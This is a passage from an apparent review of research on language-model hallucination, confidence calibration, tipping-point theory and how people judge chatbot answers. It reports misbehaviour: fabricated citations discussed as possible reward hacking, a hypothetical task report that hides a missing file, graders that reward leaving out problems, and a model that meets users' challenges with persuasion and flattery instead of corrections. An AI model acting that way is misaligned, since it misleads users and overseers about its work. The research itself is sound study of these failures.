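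Part of the increase came from the chat format, but three post-trained models still made between 4 and 14 times as many of these errors as the base models when Huang and colleagues gave both groups the same plain prompts. The post-trained models repeated 68.4% of the errors when the researchers asked the question again, and the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.51 for these models, compared with 0.78 for the base models. Wording that matched the models' confidence would not have warned readers about most of these errors, because that confidence was too high.

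Preference training can make a model hedge more. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes using another AI model's ratings to train a model that describes images. After training, phrases such as "appears to be" became about twice as common, and "seems to be" about four times as common. This suggests that a model learns whatever style the rating model scores highly. The result doesn't show that the extra hedges fell on the doubtful claims, and if a model hedges every claim, users still can't tell which ones are doubtful.

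A citation can make an answer look well supported, much as a confident tone can. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of open models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Overall, the fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models as a group. Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether they were real. It rated the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, largely because they contained more citations.

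These results fit the idea that training rewards the appearance of support. But Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be greatest where the pressure to fabricate was strongest, and it was not. Post-trained models may instead be better at doing what users ask, including supplying citations when they have none. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", because only an experiment that changed the reward during training could establish the cause.

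### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If a model earns one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, it can claim to be 100% sure every time at no cost. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that training with such all-or-nothing rewards makes calibration worse. The MIT technique mentioned earlier also charges for misplaced confidence. It subtracts a Brier penalty from the point for correctness,

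$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If the answer's true chance of being correct is *p*, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals *p*, so the average reward is highest when the model states its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.20 for stating 100%. The first term grows with *p*, so the model still gets a higher reward for choosing its best answer. With the Brier penalty alone, it could give an answer that was certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty.

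This reward cannot give a model the ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones. A model that lacks this ability entirely earns the most by stating its overall accuracy every time, like System A. Hu and colleagues conclude that training models to express uncertainty reduces overconfidence but does not eliminate it.

Developers can also try to limit the damage from preference training. Huang and colleagues changed DPO so that it stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers when the model has little basis for its choice. In Mistral-7B, this removed up to 850 (35.3%) of the near-certain errors that ordinary DPO produced. That would leave more than 1,500, compared with 97 in the base model.

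*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes training a model on example answers whose hedges match its own confidence. Yona and colleagues point out that training on fixed examples can change what the model knows, so a hedge that was right when the researchers wrote the example may be wrong by the end of training. The model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure person, regardless of its confidence.

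### Reports that leave out what went wrong

Many models now carry out tasks, such as changing software or preparing a spreadsheet, and then report on what they did. These reports can mislead by leaving things out. Suppose an assistant cannot find the sales file for March, adds up the other eleven months and writes "I have calculated the total from the available files." This sentence is true and the model may be rightly sure of it, so the answer would get a perfect faithfulness score. The formula covers only the claims an answer makes, and this answer does not mention that the March file is missing.

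Yona and colleagues cite research in which models were trained to confess to deliberate safety violations, but this did not carry over to hallucinations. Reporting a missing file may be more like confessing to a violation, because the failed search is already in the model's input when it writes the report.

Training against bad behaviour could also make a model's reporting worse if it penalises the model for admitting the behaviour. A grader who marks down every report that mentions a problem rewards the model for leaving problems out, whether or not the problems become rarer.

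Readers can detect omissions only by comparing the report with a record of what the model did, such as a log of the files it opened.

### Should models hedge the way people do?

Ulmer and colleagues propose "anthropomimetic uncertainty", the idea that models should imitate how people express doubt. They reviewed 53 papers on the subject and found that most relied on simple prompts and numerical confidence. A number can make the model's confidence seem more precise than it is. Words are vaguer, which can help when nobody knows the exact probability, and they fit naturally into conversation.

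Words that express uncertainty are also vague. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, regardless of how sure they are. Listeners take "possible" to mean a higher probability when the illness in question is more serious. A model that copied these habits would sound more human, but it might describe the same 60% confidence differently to a manager and a trainee, which would make its wording a worse guide to its confidence.

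Current models are inconsistent in how they use words that strengthen or weaken a claim. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. In some cases, the strength of the wording matched the correctness of the claim perfectly, while in others the stronger wording went with incorrect claims.

A more basic objection is that a model's hedges gain credibility by sounding human. People trust a colleague's "I'm fairly sure" partly because the colleague has a reputation to lose. Research cited by Ulmer and colleagues suggests that hedging helps speakers keep people's trust when the speakers turn out to be wrong. A model could gain the same benefit by learning where hedges usually appear in text, even if its hedges had nothing to do with its confidence. Yona and colleagues compare a faithful model to a doctor who separates firm diagnoses from hypotheses,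 but patients also rely on the doctor's training and licence.

Imitating human wording is easier to defend if developers tie each phrase to measured confidence and leave out phrases that imply human experience. Yona and colleagues suggest "I do not recall X" for a gap in a model's knowledge, but this sounds as though the model has searched its memory. "I get different answers when I try this question again" would be more accurate, provided the system had actually tried the question more than once.

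## Can the point where a response turns wrong be predicted?

Johnson and Huo want to forecast how much good output a model will produce before its first bad output, whereas a confidence score rates an answer or a claim. They call the switch from good to bad output a tipping point, and since April 2025 they have published a series of papers that derive a formula for it from the arithmetic inside the model.

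The theory uses letters to stand for types of content. For a question about the Earth's shape, A is neutral text such as "Is it flat?", B is good output ("Round"), D is bad output ("Flat") and C is anything else. A response that starts well and then goes wrong might be written as BBBDDD.

### Why good output can lead to bad

A model represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers per token, but the illustration in the February 2026 paper by Johnson and Huo uses two: A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5).

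The dot product measures how well two vectors match. To calculate it, multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the results:

$$A \cdot B = 0.4 \times 0.8 + (-0.3) \times 0 = 0.32$$

In the same way, A·D is 0.21. Dot products are larger when the two vectors point in similar directions or are longer.

Models use dot products in a component called attention, which combines the text so far into a single context vector. Attention compares the latest item with every item so far, including itself, and gives better matches larger weights. The weights add up to 1, and the context vector is the weighted average of the items. In the simplified theory, the next output is the candidate whose dot product with this average is largest.

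A response to the prompt A can then go wrong in four steps.

1. The context vector starts out equal to A. Because A·B is larger than A·D, the model writes B.
2. The text now contains A and B, so the context vector moves towards B.
3. Every further B reduces the prompt's share of the weight.
4. The context vector gets closer and closer to B, so the contest comes down to B·B against B·D. If B·D is larger, D eventually wins.

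D can match B better than B matches itself because D is the longer vector. Here B·D is 0.72 and B·B is 0.64. If all the vectors had the same length, B·B would always be larger, and output could never switch from good to bad in this way. After the switch, D·D (1.06) exceeds D·B (0.72), so the output stays bad.

Surprisingly, according to the theory, good output causes bad output by diluting the prompt. In their first paper, Johnson and Huo described this as attention "spreading so thin it suddenly snaps".

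### The formula

Suppose the conversation so far consists of items $P_1, P_2, \dots$ and the model has added $n$ copies of B. The latest item is B, so each $P_i$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(P_i \cdot B/T_{\text{eff}})$ and each B gets one proportional to $\exp(B \cdot B/T_{\text{eff}})$. The effective temperature, $T_{\text{eff}}$, controls how strongly attention favours the best matches. It is not the same as the sampling temperature described earlier. Up to a positive scaling factor, B's lead over D is

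$$\sum_i (P_i \cdot B - P_i \cdot D)\,e^{P_i \cdot B/T_{\text{eff}}} \;-\; n\,(B \cdot D - B \cdot B)\,e^{B \cdot B/T_{\text{eff}}}$$

The first part is the prompt's push towards B, which stays the same throughout the response. The second part grows with every B. The lead disappears when the two are equal, which gives the 2026 formula for the number of B's before the first D:

$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i \cdot B - P_i \cdot D)\,e^{P_i \cdot B/T_{\text{eff}}}}{(B \cdot D - B \cdot B)\,e^{B \cdot B/T_{\text{eff}}}}$$

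The result is rounded up to a whole number. If the prompt pushes towards D from the start, $n^*$ is 0 and the response is bad immediately. If B·B is larger than B·D, good output can continue indefinitely.

Take the conversation ACCA with an effective temperature of 1. Each A contributes 0.11 × e^0.32, or 0.1515, to the top of the fraction. The bottom is 0.08 × e^0.64, or 0.1517. With C = (0.2, 0.2), which matches D better than B, each C contributes −0.1408:

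$$n^* = \frac{2 \times (0.1515 - 0.1408)}{0.1517} \approx 0.14, \text{ rounded up to } 1$$

With C = (−0.2, −0.2), each C contributes +0.1023:

$$n^* = \frac{2 \times (0.1515 + 0.1023)}{0.1517} \approx 3.3, \text{ rounded up to } 4$$

The table follows the second case, assuming that the only possible outputs are B and D.

| B's written so far | Prompt's share of attention | B's lead over D | Next output |
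|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.056 | B |
| 2 | 54% | 0.025 | B |
| 3 | 44% | 0.005 | B |
| 4 | 37% | −0.008 | D |

The lead shrinks with every step, but a reader would see four good outputs and no sign of the change.

### What it means for a prompt

Without the two C's, the same formula gives an $n^*$ of 2. Adding text to a prompt can therefore make the switch happen earlier or later, depending on whether the text is closer to D or to B in the model's vectors. Johnson and Huo show that GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, gave good or bad answers about vaccines and self-harm depending on what it had already been asked about the Earth's shape.

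Users cannot see these vectors, so they can make little practical use of the formula. Johnson and Huo do offer some advice about politeness in the April 2025 paper, arguing that "please" and "thank you" have almost no effect because their vectors should be nearly at right angles to both B and D, which makes the dot products close to zero. Four months later, in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, Johnson and Huo (2025) used politeness as a possible example of C content that does overlap with B and D, and that creates an extra tipping point. The formula is consistent with either case, so someone would have to measure the vectors in a particular model to find out which applies.

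The same paper describes the tipping point as "hard-wired" once a response begins, because the prompt and the training fix every dot product. This holds only if the model always picks the top-scoring output. Ordinary chatbots choose outputs with some randomness, which would make the tipping point less definite.

### How well the formula did

In February 2026, Johnson and Huo reported a test of six open models from OpenAI, Meta and the research group EleutherAI, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. They used the prompts "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?" For each prompt, they wrote six good phrases and six bad ones, and averaged the activations from the model's second-to-last layer to get B and D. They then let the model write one token and used the formula to predict whether it would switch to bad output immediately or after a delay.

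The prediction was right for 16 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Always predicting an immediate switch would have been right for 13. A method that is right 13 times in 18 on average would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time by luck, even if the cases were independent. The cases were not fully independent, because every model received the same three prompts and sets of phrases.

A more serious problem is how the researchers identified switches. They recorded one as soon as the text's activations had at least as large a dot product with D as with B. The method predicts an immediate switch when this same comparison favours D after the first token, so for immediate switches the prediction and the observation seem to be almost the same measurement.

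Checking the meaning of the text is a better test. Claude labelled 704 generated sentences as good or bad, and its labels matched manual ones. The sentence labels also matched the dot-product measure in 16 of the 18 cases, a separate result from the formula's 16 correct predictions. Both disagreements involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", so its vector is close to D even though it is true. This is a serious weakness in a method for detecting falsehoods, because one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

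The "bad" label also covered off-topic and degenerate text, so a switch to D did not always mean that a model had started making false claims. The main results distinguish only between immediate and delayed switches, so a reader could not use them to work out which sentence to check.

### From one attention head to a whole model

The formula describes a single attention head, while real models have many heads in each of many layers, along with other components. In *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (*PNAS Nexus*), Johnson and Huo (2026) argue that the layers amplify the effect rather than weaken it. In the open models they examined, the gaps between the competing dot products grew by up to 617 times from the first layer to the second-to-last. They report that the formula was right in 94% of non-ambiguous cases across six models. This matches the February result, in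 which 15 of 16 predictions were correct after excluding two borderline cases.

They also accept that the picture is extremely simplified and compare it to a paper plane, which cannot capture all the details of modern aviation.

In a third 2026 paper, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo followed the competition between answers through Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They found that the model's state leaned slightly towards the good answer about the Earth's shape in the first few layers and moved towards the bad one only in deeper layers. The signal grew by a factor of 327 to 405 for the three contested prompts, but by a factor of only 25 for "What is the capital of France?" This is evidence that the competition develops inside the network and that the input vectors alone do not determine its outcome.

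The latest version drops the restriction to one layer. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, track the share of the prompt that survives in the model's state after any number of layers. For a prompt A, the switch comes when this share falls to

$$m^* = \frac{B \cdot (D - B)}{(A - B) \cdot (B - D)}$$

With the vectors used above, this is 0.08/0.19, or about 42%. Every layer adds some of the prompt back in, so deeper models should tip later. Huo and Johnson also removed everything except attention from GPT-2, and it still tipped into repeating itself, so attention alone can cause at least this kind of failure.

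With Pythia-12B included, 19 of 21 predictions were correct, so all three new ones were correct. The May paper calculates the odds of doing this well by chance using a 50% baseline. That is too low, because always predicting an immediate switch had already scored 72% in February. Huo and Johnson acknowledge in their supplement that the numbers of immediate and delayed cases are unbalanced and that the cases are not independent. They also state that the mechanism does not cover every way a language model can fail.

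### Where the theory can be applied

Someone has to define good and bad before the formula can predict anything. That is easy for the shape of the Earth. For a legal assistant, Johnson and Huo suggest building B from codified case law and professional-conduct rules, and D from the records of lawyers sanctioned for misconduct. This probably would not have caught *Varghese*. An invented citation has the same form as a genuine one, and an average over misconduct records may be no closer to it than B is. The detector of invented names and citations described earlier learned from many individually labelled examples, which seems a more promising way to tell invented citations from genuine ones.

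The formula also requires the model's activations, so a developer could apply it but a chatbot user cannot. Johnson and Huo propose a monitor that would run alongside the model and warn when $n^*$ gets low. It would need only a few dot products per token, so it would suit models that run offline on phones.

For large commercial chatbots, the evidence is indirect. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 60 high-risk prompts to GPT-4o 20 times each and judged 53% of the responses harmful. Johnson and Huo see signs of their formula in the results, such as harm rates that differed by topic and mixed outcomes when the same prompt was repeated. They maintain that these features follow from distinct parts of the formula and are not generic properties of language models. But harm could vary by topic for many other reasons, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4o's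 activations matched the theory. Harmful advice can also be factually accurate, so these results provide little evidence about false statements.

Johnson and Huo argue that safety training can push B and D apart for particular topics but cannot remove the competition between them, so tipping can return on a new topic or under a hostile prompt. A second study by the same campaign group tested how ten chatbots responded to users planning violent attacks. The share of harmful responses ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity. Johnson and Huo take these failures as a sign that the competition persists. The wide range suggests that developers' choices also matter a great deal.

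Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to see what predicted a bad one. The replies came from their largest dataset, chat logs that Stanford researchers collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The share of bad content earlier in the conversation had an odds ratio of 4.7, where 1 means no association. A bad user message immediately before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7. Conversation length had an odds ratio of 1.04, which is consistent with no effect. Johnson and Huo conclude that the results fit their theory and rule out three others: that chatbots get worse simply because conversations are long, because they react to the last message, or because they stick to a topic.

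The finding about length is useful, but the other results are weaker support for the theory. Johnson and Huo say that the analysis used labels on messages and did not test the geometry of the model's activations. Its three predictors are also different kinds of quantity (a share, a yes-or-no value and a length), so ranking them by odds ratio is an unreliable way to choose between theories.

All the accuracy figures for the formula come from Johnson and Huo. They cite legal commentary and independent physics work on GPT-2 as signs of outside interest in their single-head version. Neither replaces having another group test the predictions on new prompts, with people judging the output.

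### Errors that later text builds on

The Stanford pattern also fits a simpler explanation, separate from the three rivals. A model's output becomes part of its input, so one error can lead to more. Once a draft has named *Varghese*, natural continuations include a sentence about what the court held and a paragraph applying that holding to the client.

In the earlier example of 20 independent claims, each 98% likely to be correct, answers with at least one error contain 1.2 errors on average. Now suppose the chance of an error rises from 2% to 20% for every claim after the first false one. The share of answers with no errors is still 67%, but the flawed answers now contain about three false claims on average.

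The error-accumulation account and the tipping theory differ on the role of good text. In Johnson and Huo's formula, good text causes the switch by diluting the prompt. If errors merely accumulate, good text is harmless and the first error has some other cause, such as a gap in the model's knowledge. Researchers could test this by replacing the first false sentence with a true one and letting the model continue. If errors accumulate, the rest of the answer should improve. According to the formula, the added true sentence would dilute the prompt further, so the next output should be bad again.

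### What happens over several turns

Errors can also carry over from one reply to the next. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Except in programming, the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge then finds the source, reads the full text where it can, and checks that it exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In programming, the whole response counts as a hallucination if the judge finds any invented package or function.

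The table shows hallucination rates for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
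| The same with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better, since the more capable models in each family hallucinated less. The rates also don't measure how many statements are false, because the judge fails any claim that its source supports only in part and any true claim with a wrong citation. On about 120 claims that two people also checked, the judge agreed with them 97% of the time on whether the reference was correct and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

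On research questions, web search cut the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% still contained something the source did not support. A reader who only checks that a cited paper exists would miss these errors.

Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. They found some direct evidence in the research questions, where about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answers reappeared later, depending on the model. Most did not reappear, so repeated citations can explain only part of the rise. Another possible explanation is that the follow-up questions were harder. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, and Fan and colleagues suggest that this was because the questions became narrower, for example moving from building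 a program to fixing one function.

The content of the next sentence may therefore matter more than its position. In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models tended to guess when asked about obscure real artworks and papers, but were more likely to decline questions about ones that did not exist. A long answer can shift from familiar material to obscure details and back within a paragraph. The simulated Mata draft goes wrong at such a shift, from a well-known treaty to one specific case that supports the client. Readers can look for these shifts without access to the model, although many of the obscure details they find will be correct.

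## How readers judge answers, and how often they catch errors

Readers usually have only the text of an answer to judge it by. Researchers can also measure the model's internal confidence in the answer and so work out how much useful information the reader doesn't get. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) did this for three models that are now old.

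### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

The first experiment had three steps.

1. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers computed each model's confidence from its token probabilities.
2. The model wrote an explanation of its answer.
3. Participants read the question and the explanation, without seeing the confidence score, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

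The 122 participants rated 40 answers each. The researchers then calculated expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC twice, once from the model's confidence and once from the participants' estimates. The two gaps are the differences between the results:

$$\text{calibration gap} = \text{ECE}_{\text{people}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{model}}$$

$$\text{discrimination gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{model}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{people}}$$

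| | ECE, model | ECE, people | AUROC, model | AUROC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier example, someone who checked 40 of 100 answers at random found 12 of the 30 errors. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.59 would raise the number of errors found to about 15, and an AUROC of 0.75 would raise it to about 20.

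The calibration figures are harder to interpret because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of the selected questions correctly, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from, so someone with a sensible idea of its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The selection can't explain the result for PaLM2, whose accuracy was about 50% in both sets, and it doesn't affect discrimination.

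Among people who rated GPT-3.5's answers, those who said they knew more about a topic were not clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

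### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or close variants. The researchers used each phrase about equally often for every question, so the phrases carried no information about which answers were right. Participants still gave higher estimates when the phrase expressed more confidence.

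To test the effect of phrases that reflect the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the phrase happened to match that confidence. For GPT-3.5, a match was "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above 75%. Both gaps were smaller in these ratings.

| | Calibration gap, original wording | Matched wording | Discrimination gap, original wording | Matched wording |
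|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| PaLM2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The negative number means people's estimates were better calibrated than the model's own confidence. These are probably best-case figures, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average improvement across all the cut-offs they tried was a little more than half the improvement at the best ones. Nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

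Matched wording did not help people choose better answers to the multiple-choice questions. They could recognise more of the doubtful answers but didn't know enough to replace them. Someone who can look things up might benefit more.

### Length, fluency and friendliness

The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long versions had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third set gave only the answer and the phrase about confidence. People gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people were reading shallowly and using length as a cue.

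Fluency can have a similar effect. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes research in which users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information. The systems differed in both eloquence and accuracy, so the equal ratings mean that eloquence made up for the errors, not that accuracy made no difference to users.

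How people talk is often a reasonable clue to what they know. *Why we believe chatbots* draws on the theory that people apply the social habits they use with each other to computers that behave like humans, treating politeness, coherence and responsiveness as signs of competence. A language model can produce all three whether or not its answer is correct.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether conversational style affects trust, using 477 people who believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prepared question and received misinformation, written in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People trusted the more conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to conversational style making people less likely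 to think of the system as a machine that lacks human judgement.

The experiment also varied whether people could check the answer. Some had no way to check, some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button and some could choose whether to click it. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that nearly half of those with the optional button used it. Trust fell only among people who clicked, not among those who just saw the icon. Because every answer was false, the lower trust could mean that people became better at spotting false claims or that they became more suspicious of the assistant.

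A pleasant manner can make people more or less likely to accept an AI's errors. *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, reports that politeness made people less susceptible in an experiment where they took a difficult quiz. But Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that a warm chatbot led people to agree with more of its wrong answers. The results may be compatible, since a chatbot can be polite without being warm or chatty, but they make it risky to generalise about "tone".

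### How AI advice displaces "I don't know"

In the exam experiment, participants had to choose an answer even if they had no idea. Outside a laboratory, people can decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total to test whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline.

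Every participant got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose these questions so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always made up an answer. The three stronger models they checked, including GPT-5.5, often got the same questions right, but all three failed on the hardest one.

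Participants could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know. A hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

- Study 1a (314 people) let one group put each question to the live model if they wished, while the other group had no AI.
- Study 1b (310 people) replaced the live model, which had failed to respond to about 10% of requests, with recorded answers from it.
- Study 2 (812 people) added money for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. Everyone also rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
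- Study 3 (843 people) dropped the confidence ratings and reminded people of the money before each question.
- Study 4 (853 people) displayed the AI's answer automatically.

| | Withheld, no AI | Withheld, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
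| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Withheld answers fell sharply in every row, and it made little difference whether people asked for the advice or simply saw it. In Study 2, average confidence with no money at stake rose from 29.6 to 75.9. People also gave fewer correct answers with the AI than without it, so it must have not only filled gaps in their knowledge but also led some of them to give up answers they would otherwise have got right.

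Money made people slightly more careful. In Study 2, with money at stake, they asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, down from 5.44 without it, and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of money on withholding, but none of the three studies supported this. Money had a small effect, if any, with or without the AI.

The payment rule also shows where people went wrong. Because gains and losses were equal, people should have answered only when they were more than 50% confident. When money was at stake in Study 2, people without AI were right 33% of the time and wrong 46%, so they already guessed too often and lost about 1.3 cents per question. People with AI were right 17% of the time and wrong 81%, and lost about 6.4 cents. But their average confidence was 73.5, and someone that confident should answer, so their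 main mistake was believing the AI's advice, which led them to answer.

We can learn little about ordinary use from the accuracy figures, because the researchers picked questions the model would get wrong. The result for withholding is more informative, but it also comes from six questions on one narrow subject. Marcoccia and colleagues expect the result to hold wherever an AI readily gives a confident answer, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether withholding falls as far when the advice is usually right.

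### Is it a mistake to trust a system that is usually right?

Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational, but argue that their participants' behaviour cannot count as sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. This does not seem to follow. Whether delegation is sensible depends on what people know when they delegate, and the participants had little reason to suspect that someone had chosen the questions to make the AI fail. A person whose chatbot usually answers film questions well could reasonably have been 75% confident.

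Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, provide a fairer test, because their AI was sometimes right. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved reasoning problems adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. They could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions determined at random whether it would give a correct or a faulty answer. Participants consulted it on more than half of the problems.

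In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 when the chatbot was wrong. People also became more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call adopting the AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". It was more common among people who trusted AI more, and among those who scored lower on fluid intelligence and enjoyment of effortful thinking.

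The same two numbers can also support the rational view. If the chatbot is right with probability *p* and people use it in the same way whatever *p* is, the average change in accuracy is

$$25p - 15(1-p)$$

The average gain is positive whenever the chatbot's accuracy, *p*, is above 37.5%. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, people would gain 21 points on average, even though they would accept some of its wrong answers. Someone who wanted to do well on these problems and knew nothing else about the chatbot should probably have used it.

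Checking also takes time. Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, an error would waste an hour of the user's time, and a reliable check takes five minutes. Skipping the check wastes three minutes on average, which is less than the check takes, so trusting the answer is the better choice. If an error would waste 40 hours, the average loss rises to two hours, and the five-minute check is worthwhile.

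So trusting most answers can be rational, as long as people check more when an error would have serious consequences. Having money at stake did have this kind of effect in the film studies, but the stake was only 10 cents, which makes them a weak test. Mata's lawyers had far more to lose and still did not look up *Varghese*.

The argument also depends on using the right figure for how often the system is correct. The New Daily (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which chatbots on their own gave the right medical answer almost 95% of the time. People who used the same chatbots got the right answer less than 35% of the time, which was no better than people who didn't use them. The figures don't show whether the users received wrong answers or failed to recognise right ones. Either way, a user who relied on the 95% figure would have badly overestimated their own chance of getting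 the right answer.

And even the right average, like System A's constant score, doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

### Why experience teaches users so little

People can learn from trusting a wrong answer only if they find out it was wrong. If a chatbot gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong and a user discovers two of those errors, the chatbot appears 98% accurate to that user. The errors users find are likely to be the obvious ones, so they have a poor idea of what the others look like.

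How hard a question seems also doesn't help readers much in judging the answer. SRI, a research institute, describes a chatbot that correctly named spinal injuries as a danger of diving into swimming pools but could not give a straight answer about what a swimming pool is for. Current chatbots would be very unlikely to fail on that question, but the film questions show the same mismatch, since a child who has just watched *Momo* could say what colour the turtle is.

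What a user learns about a model's reliability on one topic may not hold for another. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a test in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references on subjects with a broad scientific consensus, considerably fewer than in earlier studies. A scientist who checks references in such a field and finds them all genuine could easily trust the next one in a more obscure field.

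What users learn about a model's errors can also go out of date when the model changes. Someone who learned to distrust a chatbot's references might check that each paper exists, but this does little to catch the overclaims Illingworth describes in newer models.

Questioning a chatbot about its answer is an unreliable way to check it. Axios describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The model responded with persuasion instead of corrections, and the more they pushed back, the more techniques it used, including flattery. Other chatbots give in immediately and then make another mistake. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), a thesis on how people respond to chatbot errors, describes how some users test a chatbot with questions they can already answer. This gives them real feedback, but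 only on those questions.

The experiments described so far offer some evidence that people do not notice when a system's confidence is misleading. In the study of reworded explanations, "I am sure" was no more likely to accompany a right answer than "I am not sure", yet people kept relying on the phrases. In Study 2 of the film experiments, people without money at stake asked for advice on an average of 5.44 of six questions, so few can have given up on the AI after its first wrong answers. Neither result is surprising, because participants in both studies were not told which answers were right.

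In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants learned after each problem whether they had got it right, and earned money for correct answers. A faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy. The faults came at random, so participants could learn from the feedback that the chatbot made errors, but not which kinds of problem to watch for. They could catch a particular error only by working through the problem.

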